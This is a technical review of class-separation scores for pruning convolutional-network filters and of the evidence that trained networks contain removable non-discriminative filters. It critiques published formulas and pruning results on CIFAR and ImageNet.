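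Using x² as the feature helps. Its averages are 1 and 9, and its variances are 2 and 162 (the variance of x² is twice the squared variance of x). This gives F = 64/164, or 0.39, and a bound of about 0.16. The bound is still low, partly because squaring exaggerates the largest outputs, which inflates the variance. Using |x| instead raises the bound to about 0.26.

Murti and Bhattacharyya ran similar experiments on two zero-mean Gaussians and on two interlocking spirals of points. The Fisher bound outperformed the minimax bound on both, and adding higher powers of the data improved the results, especially for the Gaussians. This explains why their pruning score includes the square of a filter's summed output, which lets a simple witness use information that a linear function can't.

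### Scoring a layer

For pruning, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Pass the sample images through the network and reduce each of the filter's feature maps to its sum, s.
2. Pick one class. Compute the averages, variances and covariance of s and s² for images of that class, and again for all other images.
3. Find the weighted sum of s and s² that best separates the two groups, and record its score.
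4. Repeat for every class, and take the lowest score as the score of the filter.
5. In each layer, keep a preset number of the highest-scoring filters and delete the rest.

For class unlearning, there is only one class to score, and the algorithm deletes the filters with the highest scores instead of the lowest.

The printed scoring formulas omit the factor of ½ from the witness bound, which doubles every score. This doesn't change the ranking, but the scores are no longer lower bounds on TV. A filter that separates a class perfectly can score 2, although TV is at most 1.

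The unlearning experiments use a fixed witness, the exponential of the feature map's overall magnitude, so there are no weights to find. Unless it is shifted first, a witness that is always positive cannot give a bound on TV above ½, even if the two groups don't overlap at all. This is because the squared difference between two positive averages cannot exceed the square of the larger average, which cannot exceed the average of f² for that group. The exponential also lets a few images with very large outputs dominate the averages. The scores can still rank filters, but they are poor estimates of TV.

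Scoring takes little computation once the images have been through the network. With a fixed witness, the algorithm stores four numbers for each filter and class (the averages of f and f² for the class and for its complement), and the computation grows in proportion to the number of filters times the number of classes. According to Murti and Bhattacharyya, the Fisher version with n features takes n² times as much computation and the minimax version takes n³ times as much, but both are manageable with two features.

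### How many images are enough?

The unlearning experiments used 256 images of the class to be forgotten and 1,024 images of other classes, all from the training set. The ImageNet pruning experiments used 30,000 validation images, an average of only 30 per class.

Averages are much less noisy than histograms. For the useless cat filter, with 400 cats and 3,600 other images, chance alone gives a Fisher bound of about 0.001 with two features, compared with 0.15 for a histogram with 50 bins. With 30 images of a class and nearly 30,000 others, the bound is about 0.02 by chance. That is small, but the differences that matter among the lowest-ranked filters are small too. If a class shifts a Gaussian output enough to give a TV of 0.05, the true Fisher bound is only 0.004, which is too small to detect reliably with 30 images. The filter's final score is also the lowest of 1,000 such estimates, so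 chance will partly determine the order of the weakest filters on ImageNet.

These figures assume that extreme outputs are rare. With s² as a feature, the variances depend on the fourth power of s, so one extreme image can change them a lot. Scoring whole maps would be harder still, because the covariance matrix of a 28-by-28 map has more than 300,000 distinct numbers to estimate. Murti and Bhattacharyya note that maps closer to the output are smaller, so the number of images can exceed the number of entries in a map. Each map in the fifth layer of their CIFAR-10 VGG16 has 64 entries.

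They also give a cautious version of the bound for when the maximum estimation errors are known. It moves the two means as close together as the errors allow and increases each second moment (the average of f²) by its maximum error. In the running example, suppose each mean could be off by 0.05 and each second moment by 0.02. The difference between the means shrinks from 1 to 0.9, the sum of the second moments grows from 1 to 1.04, and the bound falls from 0.50 to 0.39. The theorem as printed again lacks the factor of ½ and cannot be correct without it. If f is always +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and there is no estimation error, the printed formula gives a lower bound of 2 on TV, which cannot exceed 1.

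### What a low score leaves open

A high lower bound proves that a filter separates a class, apart from sampling error, but a low one proves almost nothing because the true TV could be anywhere between the bound and 1. Suppose a filter outputs −1 for half of the cat images and +1 for the other half, while for images of other classes it outputs −0.5 80% of the time and 2 the other 20%. The two groups share no outputs, so the filter identifies cats perfectly and the true TV is 1. But both groups have an average output of 0 and an average squared output of 1, so the filter's score is exactly 0, even with s² included.

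This example is contrived, but the Fisher bound can also misrank less extreme filters. Two Gaussians of equal width with means one standard deviation apart have a TV of 0.38 and a Fisher bound of 0.20. The zero-mean pair with variances of 1 and 9 has a higher TV, 0.48, but a lower bound, 0.16. A pruning algorithm that kept only the filter with the higher bound would keep the one that separates the classes less well.

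Pruning deletes the filters with low scores, but a low score does not guarantee that a filter separates classes poorly. Unlearning deletes the filters with high scores, which do separate the class in question. If pruning low-scoring filters makes a network perform worse, the removability claim may be false, or the score may have missed filters that separate classes well.

The Gaussian assumption is useful here because it gives an upper bound on TV as well as a lower bound. A bound in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (2018) implies that for two Gaussians with the same standard deviation, TV is at most half the distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. If the means are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, TV cannot exceed 0.05, so the filter is a poor guide to the class. Means and variances cannot justify that conclusion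 without some assumption about the shape of the distributions.

### A return to Gaussians

Levin and Singer, in their 2025 work on CoSeP, went back to Gaussians. They average each feature map over its positions to get one number per image, and fit a bell curve to each class. They then compute the Bhattacharyya distance, B, which for Gaussians is

B = F/4 + ½ ln((σ_P² + σ_Q²) / (2σ_Pσ_Q))

and convert it to the Jeffries-Matusita score, 2(1 − e^(−B)), which runs from 0 to 2. Half of this score is the squared Hellinger distance from the 2023 method, but with the term for unequal variances included. It can therefore detect classes that differ only in spread. They justify the Gaussian model by the convenience of a closed form, and do not claim that the outputs follow it.

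They also keep each filter's scores for all pairs of classes as a profile, instead of reducing them to its worst class or worst pair. Two filters with similar profiles may be redundant, while a filter that separates an unusual pair stands out even if it fails on many others. ImageNet's classes form 499,500 pairs, so they score each class against the rest and compare only the 100 best-separated classes in each layer, which leaves 4,950 pairs. This excludes the classes that a layer separates worst.

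The table compares the scores on four pairs of distributions, assuming perfect estimates. In the silent-filter case, the output is always 0 for one class. For the other class, it is 0 for 90% of images and 1 for 10%.

| Outputs for the two classes | 2023 score | Fisher bound, s only | Fisher bound, s and s² | Half the Jeffries-Matusita score | True TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, means 0 and 1, standard deviations 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
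| Gaussian, means 0, variances 1 and 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Silent filter | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | close to 1 | 0.10 |
| −1 or +1 against −0.5 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Jeffries-Matusita score works well on the second pair but badly on the silent filter. The formula treats a class with zero variance as an infinitely narrow bell curve, which barely overlaps with any wider one, so the result is almost perfect separation even though 90% of the outputs for the second class are identical to those for the first. Networks that set negative values to zero could produce filters like this, particularly in late layers, where the evidence against Gaussian outputs is strongest. For the silent filter, the Fisher bound underestimates the TV, and Nishiyama's formula gives exactly 0.10.

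## Do trained networks contain both discriminative and non-discriminative filters?

In 2014, nine years before the discriminative filters hypothesis was named, Agrawal and colleagues looked for class-separating filters in convolutional networks. They asked whether the networks contain "grandmother cells", a neuroscience term for brain cells that respond only to something very specific, such as the face of one's grandmother. A grandmother filter for cats would respond strongly to every cat and to nothing else.

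They tested the 256 filters in the fifth layer of their AlexNet-style network on cropped objects from PASCAL, a set of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. For each filter, they took the largest value in its feature map for each object and ranked the objects by that value. They then computed the filter's average precision for each class, which is high only if objects of that class rank at the top with few others among them. They found filters close to the grandmother ideal for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, even the best filters ranked many objects from other classes above a large share of the objects in that class.

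A filter can fail this test and still be discriminative. The cat filter from the earlier example has a TV of 0.8, yet half of the test images that score above 25 are not cats. Average precision is also high only for filters that respond more strongly to the class than to other images, so a filter that is active for everything except cats would separate cats perfectly but rank them all last. The shortage of grandmother filters is therefore evidence against a network with one dedicated filter per class, but not against the existence claim.

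Agrawal and colleagues also counted how many filters it takes to recognise a class. They trained a linear classifier on all 256 filters, ranked the filters by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on only the top few. The table shows how many filters these classifiers needed to reach 50% and 90% of the performance with all 256, for a network trained on ImageNet without fine-tuning on PASCAL.

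| Class | Filters for 50% | Filters for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |
| Median of all 20 classes | 10 | 40 |

These counts measure how many filters are enough, which may be far fewer than the number that separate the class. If 40 filters give 90% of the performance, the other 216 could be useless for that class, or they could repeat much of the same information. A large weight doesn't prove that a filter separates the class either, since a linear classifier may use a filter that is useless alone to cancel noise in another.

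### Filters that change the class score

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari defined "discriminative" by ablation. They took an AlexNet fine-tuned for object detection, set the feature map of one fifth-layer filter to zero, and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. For filter j, the average fall over the N images of a class is

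δ_j = (1/N) Σ_i (s_i − s_i^j)

where s_i is the score for image i with every filter in place and s_i^j is the score without filter j. They called a filter discriminative for the class if δ_j was more than twice the standard deviation of δ across the layer's 256 filters. On average, nine filters per class passed.

This rule would find a few filters in almost any layer. If the 256 values were just noise following a bell curve around zero, about six would pass. Nine is not many more, so the count is weak evidence that these filters are special.

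The group ablations are better evidence. Zeroing the 247 or so non-discriminative filters lowered the average class score of 69.2 by 28.8, as mentioned earlier, but zeroing just the nine or so discriminative ones lowered it by 48.6. Random noise would not produce such a lopsided result. (The two falls add up to more than 69.2, so the groups' contributions are not simply additive.)

Human judgements also suggest that discriminative filters differ from the rest. Two annotators looked at the ten strongest responses of each filter for each class and recorded whether the filter consistently responded to one recognisable concept. On average, 7% of all filters responded to a part of the object, such as a wheel or a head, compared with 40% of the discriminative ones. About 78% of all filters matched no concept, compared with 18% of the discriminative ones.

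Across the 16 classes, 105 filters were discriminative for at least one class and 151 were discriminative for none. Each class had nine discriminative filters, which makes 144 when shared filters are counted once per class, so each of the 105 was discriminative for about 1.4 classes on average. However, δ measures a filter's effect on the output, not how well it separates classes. The study shows that filters in one layer can differ greatly in influence, which is closer to the importance claim than to the existence claim.

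### The Gaussian confusion measure

*Understanding convolutional neural networks via discriminant feature analysis* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) measured separation more directly. The study fitted one bell curve to a filter's responses to a class and another to its responses to all other objects, then placed a cut-off halfway between the two means. The decision error, E, is the share of the class below the cut-off plus the share of other objects above it. If the two curves have equal widths, E equals 1 − TV.

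They computed E for every class, kept the class with the lowest value, and combined that error with m, the filter's mean response to the class:

GCM = (E / average E) / (m / average m)

The averages are over the filters in the layer. A low Gaussian confusion measure (GCM) means that the filter separates its best class well and responds strongly to it. Murti and Bhattacharyya's η instead depends on the worst class and ignores response strength.

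In the fifth layer of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, only three of the 256 filters stood out for the class "person", with GCM values of 0.05, 0.17 and 0.9. A filter with an average error and an average response would score 1, so 0.9 seems too high for a filter that stands out. It may be a misprint for 0.09.

Xu and colleagues found several kinds of filter in this layer. One responded mainly to dogs. Another responded to wheels, and separated bicycles and motorbikes from everything else but not from each other. A third separated cats, dogs and horses because it responded to each animal's ears with a different strength. A filter for mesh-like textures could hardly separate any of the 20 classes, and the responses of a filter for parallel vertical lines covered the same range for every class. The next layer's weights for the vertical-line filter were close to zero, so the filter had almost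 no effect on that layer's output.

The dog filter and the vertical-line filter are a clear example of both kinds in one layer, if the bell curves describe their responses well. Other filters were harder to classify. Three filters, which responded to a car's tail, window and head respectively, each had a high decision error alone and could confuse cars with classes such as birds and buses. To test them together, Xu and colleagues took the 200 objects whose responses were closest to the highest values observed. With the tail filter alone, 54% of these objects were cars. Adding the window filter raised the share to 86%, and adding the head filter raised it to 90%.

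### LDIFF and the per-filter plots

In 2023, Murti and colleagues introduced LDIFF, a heuristic score for how far a layer mixes discriminative and non-discriminative filters. In their experiments, a layer's LDIFF score indicated how well the network performed after filters in that layer were randomly pruned (deleted regardless of how well they separate classes).

A plausible reason for the connection is that when only a few filters in a layer separate the classes, random pruning will sometimes delete those few. If all the filters separate the classes about equally well, it may not matter much which ones are deleted. The result suggests that separation scores give some information about how a network behaves when it loses filters. But a score that ranks layers from less mixed to more mixed doesn't show that filters fall into two kinds, even in the most mixed layer.

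The 2024 paper by Murti and Bhattacharyya has the most direct evidence, in the form of plots with one score per filter. They plotted scores for aeroplanes, cats and ships (CIFAR-10 classes 0, 3 and 8) in four layers each of a VGG16 and a ResNet56, and report that discriminative and non-discriminative filters are clearly identifiable. (The text describes the plotted values as η_c, which is low for a discriminative filter, but the captions label them as witness scores, which are high for one.)

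Some filters separated more than one class. In the first layer of the ResNet56, the same filter was discriminative for both aeroplanes and ships. The two classes also shared discriminative filters in the first and fifth layers of the VGG16. A likely reason is that photographs of both often have a lot of sky or water in the background. Xu and colleagues found that three filters in CaffeNet that helped to pick out aeroplanes were responding to blue or grey backgrounds. A filter can therefore be discriminative for a class without detecting the object itself.

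The plots are good evidence that scores vary within a layer, but Murti and Bhattacharyya identified the two kinds of filter by eye, without setting a cut-off or giving counts. The four VGG16 layers would contain 1,344 filters in the standard design, and the plots cover three of the ten classes. The low scores are less informative than the high ones because the scoring method gives only lower bounds on separation.

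### Depth and the number of classes

Agrawal and colleagues found that filters became more selective from the first layer to the seventh, both before and after fine-tuning on PASCAL. To measure selectivity, they took all of a filter's responses above a cut-off and calculated the entropy of their class labels, which is low when most of the strong responses come from a few classes. They then averaged over cut-offs to score each filter. Fine-tuning changed selectivity significantly only in layers six and seven, which are fully connected.

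The first-layer filters that separate aeroplanes and ships are compatible with this trend. An early filter may separate images with a lot of blue from images without, which helps with several classes. A late filter can combine many earlier patterns and respond to something closer to a single class. But the filter counts show that even in the fifth layer, most classes depend on groups of filters. Agrawal and colleagues also compared the 50 top-ranked fifth-layer filters for each pair of classes, and found little overlap between most classes and more between related ones. Two random sets of 50 would share about 20% of their filters.

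Class-specific filters become rarer as the number of classes grows. Murti and Bhattacharyya report that they generally could not find any when a dataset had many classes. This is partly because a layer can have fewer filters than there are classes. The widest layers of a standard ResNet56 for small images have 64 filters, too few for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 to have its own. Separate filters aren't necessary, because combinations of filters can also identify classes. Seven on-or-off filters have 128 possible patterns, which is enough for 100 classes.

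A wider layer has more room for specialised filters. Xu and colleagues compared CaffeNet, which has 256 filters in its fifth layer, with VGG_M_1024, which has 512. CaffeNet had no grandmother-like filter for bottles, while VGG_M_1024 had two. The networks also differed in other ways, so width may not be the whole explanation.

The number of non-discriminative filters may also depend on network size. *CNN Filter DB* (2022), a study of the weights in a large collection of trained networks, concluded that an ideal network would have almost no sparse filters, meaning filters with weights close to zero. It interpreted a large number of them as a sign that a network is probably bigger than necessary and could be pruned. A filter with weights of exactly zero produces the same output for every image, so it is certainly non-discriminative. The existence claim may therefore hold mostly for oversized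 networks. The VGG16 in the CIFAR-10 experiments is plausibly oversized, since it was originally designed for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

### Two kinds of filter or a continuum?

The claim that trained networks contain both discriminative and non-discriminative filters is almost impossible to refute if taken literally, because some cut-off will put at least one filter on each side unless every filter in a network separates classes exactly equally well. The claim is informative only if researchers decide beforehand what results would count against it.

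One option is to require a gap in the scores, with many filters near zero, another group well above zero and few in between. Any reasonable cut-off would then give about the same number of discriminative filters. If the scores instead vary smoothly, being discriminative is a matter of degree, like being tall. The term is still useful for comparing filters, but a network has no definite number of discriminative filters, because the count depends on the cut-off. The AlexNet study's count of nine filters per class, for example, depends on its cut-off of two standard deviations.

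Variation in a plot of scores can also come from the sample of images. Suppose a layer has 512 filters that all separate cats from other images equally well. Their outputs follow bell curves of equal width, with means half a standard deviation apart, so the true TV is 0.20 for every filter and the true Fisher bound is 0.06. With 400 cats and 3,600 other images, the standard error of the difference between the means is

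√(1/400 + 1/3,600) ≈ 0.05 standard deviations

If the errors are independent, the estimated differences for the 512 filters will run from about 0.34 to 0.66. The corresponding Fisher bounds run from 0.03 to 0.10, so the top filter scores more than three times as high as the bottom one, although all 512 are equally good. Researchers can check whether such differences are due to chance by scoring the filters on two separate sets of images, since only real differences would show up in both.

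Chance probably doesn't explain all of the variation in real networks. It would be unlikely to give CaffeNet both a filter that responds mainly to dogs and one with the same range of responses for all 20 classes. But chance does make it hard to judge by eye how many filters in the middle of a plot really differ.

### Separation without training

The hypothesis is about well-trained networks, so it matters whether untrained ones contain discriminative filters too. They almost certainly do when the score is based on sums. Take a first-layer filter with 75 random weights, 25 for each colour. Adding up its whole feature map means multiplying nearly every pixel by every weight of the matching colour. Apart from pixels near the border, which the filter covers less often, the sum is

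s = w_R·R + w_G·G + w_B·B + constant

where R, G and B are the total amounts of red, green and blue in the image, and w_R, w_G and w_B are the sums of the filter's weights for each colour. (This assumes that the negative values are still in the map.) So s depends only on the image's overall colour. If aeroplane images are bluer than others, a random filter with a large w_B will tend to separate them.

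Training could even lower this score. The weights of an edge detector often add up to nearly zero, because the positive weights on one side of the edge cancel the negative weights on the other. Its s would be nearly the same for every image, so it would seem non-discriminative even if later layers depended on it. Shuffling the 25 weights within each colour would destroy the pattern the filter detects but would not change w_R, w_G or w_B, so the score would barely change. A high score based on such sums in the first layer is therefore not evidence that the filter has learned anything about the class. The formula no longer holds if negative values are set to zero before summing or if the map's magnitude is used, but random filters could still respond more to some classes than to others.

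Alain and Bengio's probes on an untrained digit classifier showed that random layers can preserve a lot of class information. Training does change the structure of the weights. *CNN Filter DB* reports that untrained networks have virtually no sparse filters and high entropy in every layer, meaning that their filters share little structure. But this difference in the weights doesn't establish a difference in how well the filters separate classes.

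Scoring the same architecture's filters on the same images before and after training would test the existence claim against this alternative, but Murti and Bhattacharyya's plots cover only trained networks. Many more high-scoring filters after training would be evidence that training creates discriminative filters. If the scores looked alike, the claim might still be true, but we could infer little from it about what networks learn.

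Agrawal and colleagues came close to such a comparison by following a network through its training on ImageNet. At several points, they trained linear classifiers on each layer's output to recognise the PASCAL classes. The table gives the classifiers' mean average precision. The earliest measurement, at 5,000 training steps, came after roughly one pass through the training images.

| Layer | 5,000 steps | 15,000 steps | 50,000 steps | 305,000 steps |
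|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.4 |
| 3 | 34.2 | 46.8 | 48.6 | 50.5 |
| 5 | 33.0 | 53.4 | 57.3 | 65.6 |
| 7 | 30.9 | 61.3 | 65.9 | 74.3 |

The first layer hardly improved after the first measurement. The fifth layer was slightly worse than the third at 5,000 steps but well ahead of it by the end. The deeper layers' advantage therefore came mostly from training, so random weights are unlikely to explain the class separation found there. This inference is weaker for individual filters, because each classifier used a whole layer, and a layer can improve through better combinations of filters even if few of them separate the classes alone.

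## Can non-discriminative filters be removed without loss?

A filter can be useless for telling classes apart on its own and still be necessary to the network. Suppose a layer has two filters. The first outputs s + n, where s is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and n is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The second outputs only n, with the same value as in the first filter's output for that image. The second filter's outputs have the same distribution for cats and dogs, so its TV is 0. But the next layer can subtract the second output from the first to get s, which classifies every image correctly.

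Without the second filter, the network has only s + n. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best rule is to predict "cat" when the output is positive, which is right about 63% of the time. Retraining the later layers cannot improve on this, because the Bayes error of the remaining output is about 37%.

This could easily happen in a real network. For example, a filter that detects fur may respond more strongly in bright photographs, and a second filter that measures only brightness would let later layers correct for brightness. The removability claim is therefore about the networks that training tends to produce, and is not a logical truth. It depends on how later layers use a filter's output, which a separation score doesn't measure. The vertical-line filter that Xu and colleagues found in CaffeNet was probably removable, but the best evidence is that the next layer gave it weights close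 to zero.

Deleting a filter can also do damage that is easy to repair. Suppose one filter outputs s, another outputs 5 for every image, and a filter in the next layer adds the two and subtracts 5. If we delete the constant filter, the filter in the next layer outputs s − 5, which is negative for both classes. A network that sets negative values to zero could then no longer tell cats from dogs. The constant filter carried no information, and changing one bias would undo the damage. So a fall in accuracy after pruning doesn't prove that the deleted filters were informative.

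### How the two algorithms delete filters

Murti and colleagues based TVSPrune on the claim that non-discriminative filters can be removed. The algorithm deletes every filter whose score for its worst pair of classes is below a threshold. They also introduced IterTVSPrune, which applies the algorithm repeatedly to reach higher sparsity. This can change which filters are deleted, because deleting filters in one layer alters the inputs to the next layer and so changes the scores there.

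The 2024 algorithm, DisCEdit-SP, instead keeps a preset number of filters with the highest separation scores in each layer and switches off the rest. In ResNets, Murti and Bhattacharyya did not apply it to the layers that shortcut connections tie together, such as the last one in each block.

Presetting the number of filters to keep makes it easy to compare methods at the same sparsity, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a layer has 100 filters, 20 of them non-discriminative, and the algorithm has to keep 60. It will delete at least 20 discriminative filters, and any loss of accuracy might come from those. A discriminativeness threshold fixed in advance would better test whether non-discriminative filters can be removed without loss. *Filter Pruning via Feature Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks* handles differences between layers by measuring each layer's effect on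 the network's output, pruning only within layers that seem redundant, and updating the list of these layers as pruning goes on.

Sparsity also overstates the share of filters removed, because removing a filter also removes the next layer's weights for that filter's output. If every layer in a plain stack loses the same share p of its filters, the network loses roughly 1 − (1 − p)² of its weights, so 63% sparsity means that about 39% of the filters are gone. In a standard VGG16, the last six convolutional layers contain 88% of the convolutional weights, so an algorithm can reach high sparsity while removing few filters from the early layers.

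### Accuracy before fine-tuning

The most direct evidence comes from pruned networks that were not retrained. The table gives the accuracy loss, in percentage points, that Murti and Bhattacharyya report for DisCEdit-SP and three other methods. L1 pruning deletes the filters with the smallest weights. CHIP, which Sui, Yin and colleagues introduced in 2021, deletes filters whose feature maps are close to combinations of the layer's other maps. Neither L1 pruning nor CHIP uses class labels.

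| Network and dataset | Sparsity | L1 | CHIP | TVSPrune | DisCEdit-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 32% | 10.52 | 2.13 | 2.20 | 1.91 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 41% | 16.59 | 6.53 | 5.21 | 4.56 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 63% | 32.8 | 12.65 | 12.79 | 10.16 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 6.55 | 1.22 | – | 0.98 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 44% | 13.8 | 4.53 | – | 2.56 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 60% | 23.67 | 8.44 | – | 6.16 |
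| ResNet50, ImageNet | 11% | 35.52 | 21.49 | 22.61 | 18.37 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 21% | – | 32.69 | 36.0 | 30.7 |

The VGG results fit the idea that these networks have a limited number of nearly dispensable filters. In VGG19, removing the first 30% of the parameters lowered accuracy by about one point, and removing the next 30% lowered it by about another five. Even the early losses aren't negligible, since VGG16 started with an error rate of 5.8%, and a loss of 1.91 points means about a third more mistakes. If all the deleted filters were non-discriminative, this contradicts the 2023 wording, under which pruning them has no impact. But we can't tell from a ranking without a cut-off whether they were.

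DisCEdit-SP lost the least accuracy in every row. It beat L1 pruning by 5.6 to 22.6 points, so class separation is a much better guide to which filters can be removed than the size of their weights. Its lead over CHIP was only 0.2 to 3.1 points. At 32% sparsity on VGG16, the lead of 0.22 points is about 13 of the 6,000 test images, which could easily be chance. TVSPrune lost more accuracy than CHIP in four of the five rows that include both.

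The comparison with CHIP matters more for the hypothesis, because CHIP ignores classes yet is only slightly worse at finding removable filters. If non-discriminative filters are removable because they don't separate classes, CHIP should do clearly worse. The two methods may mostly delete the same filters, or an oversized network may contain many different sets of removable filters. Comparing the lists of deleted filters would help decide between these explanations.

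In 2023, Murti and colleagues reported a much better result for TVSPrune, also without fine-tuning. In some cases, it lost 2% after removing up to 60% of the parameters, beating the nearest baseline by almost 10%. In the 2024 comparison, TVSPrune lost 12.79 points at 63% sparsity. The two figures may describe different networks, and the wording "up to" and "in some cases" suggests that the first is a best case. The 2024 experiments also used preset numbers of filters per layer, while the original algorithm uses a threshold and can remove more filters from layers where more are dispensable. The 2024 figures are a better guide to typical losses because they cover several networks and sparsities.

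### Early layers and ImageNet

Some layers are much harder to prune than others, including the first few layers of VGG networks, so Murti and Bhattacharyya tested those separately. In a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, they pruned three early layers at a time, deleting between 40% and 80% of the filters. A variant of DisCEdit-SP that uses both a filter's summed output and the square of that sum did better than TVSPrune and L1 pruning. At 70% sparsity in one group of layers, it left the network 6.6 points more accurate than TVSPrune did.

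So a better separation score helps in early layers, but the removability claim is probably still weakest there, for two reasons. Adding up a feature map discards its layout, which matters most in early layers, so a low score may be wrong. Even a correct low score is weak evidence that an edge detector can be removed, because its output becomes useful only when later filters combine it with others. This is the cat-and-dog problem from the noise example, but across a whole layer.

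The ImageNet results are stronger evidence against the claim. Removing 11% of the parameters of a ResNet50 cut its accuracy from 76% to about 58%. The score partly explains the drop, since it works poorly with 1,000 classes and only about 30 images of each. But CHIP and L1 pruning, which do not depend on classes, reduced accuracy even more. A more likely explanation is that this network has fewer filters to spare than a VGG16 trained to recognise only ten classes.

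Some of the lost accuracy may be easy to recover. ResNets rescale each filter's output using averages recorded during training, and these averages no longer fit once pruning has changed the inputs. Researchers could recompute them from a sample of images, without changing any weights, and measure accuracy again. If this recovered most of the 18 points, the deleted filters would look much more dispensable. If the loss remained, it would be stronger evidence against the claim that these filters can be removed from ImageNet networks without loss.

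### What fine-tuning hides

Accuracy losses are much smaller after fine-tuning. Murti and Bhattacharyya report that the fine-tuned ImageNet ResNet50 gained 0.12 points at 20.2% sparsity and lost 2.58 points at 40.8%. Without fine-tuning, the same kind of network lost 30.7 points at 21%. For VGG16 at just over 60% sparsity, fine-tuning reduced the loss from about 10 points to 0.37.

To see why this is weaker evidence, add a third filter to the noise example, with an output of n like the second. Suppose the next layer computes

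(s + n) − ½n − ½n

and so gets s exactly. If we delete one of the two noise filters, the result is s + ½n, and accuracy falls from 100% to about 75%. Fine-tuning can then double the weight on the remaining noise filter and restore perfect accuracy. The original network did rely on the deleted filter, although a retrained one can do without it. The removability claim is about the original network, so the 75% is the figure that tests it.

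The fine-tuning was also long, although Murti and Bhattacharyya describe it as minimal in their abstract. They fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 networks for 50 epochs (passes through the training images) and the ImageNet network for 100. Training a ResNet50 from scratch commonly takes about 90. The starting learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, was 0.08 on ImageNet, close to the usual 0.1. With that much retraining, the surviving filters could learn to detect much that they did not detect before.

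A smaller experiment suggests that the amount of retraining matters. With three ResNet50 networks and only 30 epochs, the average loss was 6.6 points, the smallest 3.1 and the largest 8.3. These figures imply that two of the three lost about 8 points. (The table does not state the sparsity, so a comparison with the 2.58-point loss is only suggestive.)

On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned results are at least consistent across networks. Ten VGG16 networks that DisCEdit-SP pruned to 61.2% sparsity lost between 0.19 and 0.51 points of accuracy, with an average of 0.35. In the main comparison at that sparsity, CHIP lost 0.73 points and TVSPrune lost 0.98. DisCEdit-SP's small lead is therefore probably not just the result of a lucky choice of network, although the ten-network experiment did not include the other methods.

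The CIFAR-100 results should not count as a test of the removability claim, because the networks were probably fine-tuned. Murti and Bhattacharyya write that they did not fine-tune their CIFAR-100 models, which would make these results the best evidence for the claim. Five VGG19 networks (ten, according to the table's caption) lost an average of only 0.16 points at 60.6% sparsity. But a VGG19 on CIFAR-10, a much easier task, lost 6.16 points at 60% sparsity without fine-tuning. It would be very surprising if pruning did so much less damage on the harder task, so it is more likely that the paper describes the CIFAR-100 experiment incorrectly.

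### Pruning down to guesswork

Murti and Bhattacharyya also pruned networks so heavily that the choice of filters made almost no difference to accuracy. At 84.7% sparsity, VGG16's accuracy fell from 94% by 82.9 points with DisCEdit-SP, 83.1 with CHIP and 83.4 with TVSPrune. All three pruned networks were left with about 11% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. After fine-tuning, the reported losses were 0.15, 0.20 and 0.21 points, respectively.

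Taken at face value, these results show that accuracy after fine-tuning is a poor measure of whether the deleted filters mattered. The pruned networks could no longer classify images, so the deleted filters must have included many that mattered, yet retraining recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. The methods also finished within 0.1 point of each other, so the choice of score could have made little difference to the final accuracy.

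But the fine-tuned figures do not fit the rest of the paper. The table compares them with DisCEdit-SP's fine-tuned results at lower sparsities.

| Network | Loss at lower sparsity | Loss at higher sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1.32 points at 75.05% | 0.15 points at 84.7% |
| VGG19 | 0.96 points at 76.1% | 0.16 points at 88.7% |
| ResNet56 | 1.21 points at 60.7% | 0.28 points at 74.3% |

All three networks seem to lose less accuracy when more of their parameters are removed. One unusually bad run can't explain this, since ten VGG16 networks pruned to 75.6% all lost between 1.27 and 1.38 points. The heavily pruned networks may have had more or better fine-tuning. Or the losses may be fractions with a percentage sign added by mistake, and 0.15 would mean 15 points. The three methods would then differ by up to 6 points, and the conclusion that they end up equal would be wrong.

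The collapse before fine-tuning is more believable, because a network that has lost most of its working parts would likely have accuracy near 10%. It doesn't refute the removability claim either, since at 84.7% sparsity every method probably had to delete discriminative filters to meet the preset numbers. On ImageNet, fine-tuning turned a 30.7-point loss into a small gain. That result is better evidence about fine-tuning because it doesn't depend on the doubtful figures.

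### Random deletion as a control

If a network keeps its accuracy after its low-scoring filters are removed, the scores helped only if removing the same number of random filters would have reduced accuracy more. In *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018), Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues made this comparison with VGG16 and ResNet-50. They removed 25% to 50% of the filters at random, fine-tuned the networks, and matched the accuracy of the leading pruning methods of the time. They attributed the good results mainly to the networks' plasticity, meaning their capacity to recover through further training, rather than to the choice of filters.

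In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2019) took the smaller architectures that structured pruning methods produced and trained them from random weights instead of the inherited ones. The resulting networks were at least as accurate as pruned networks that kept their weights and were fine-tuned. In some cases the pruning method still determined the number of filters in each layer, so this differs from random pruning. But the result implies that a pruned network can reach high accuracy even if none of the filters it inherited were worth keeping.

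Later work suggested that the training schedule matters even more. In *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (2020), Renda, Frankle and Carbin found that retraining with the learning rates from earlier in training recovers more accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning. In *Network Pruning That Matters* (2021), Le and Hua traced this advantage to the larger learning rate. With a suitable schedule, their randomly pruned networks could outperform carefully pruned ones that were fine-tuned conventionally. Pruning methods can therefore be compared fairly only if all the networks get the same retraining, and even then, retraining may hide differences between the filters.

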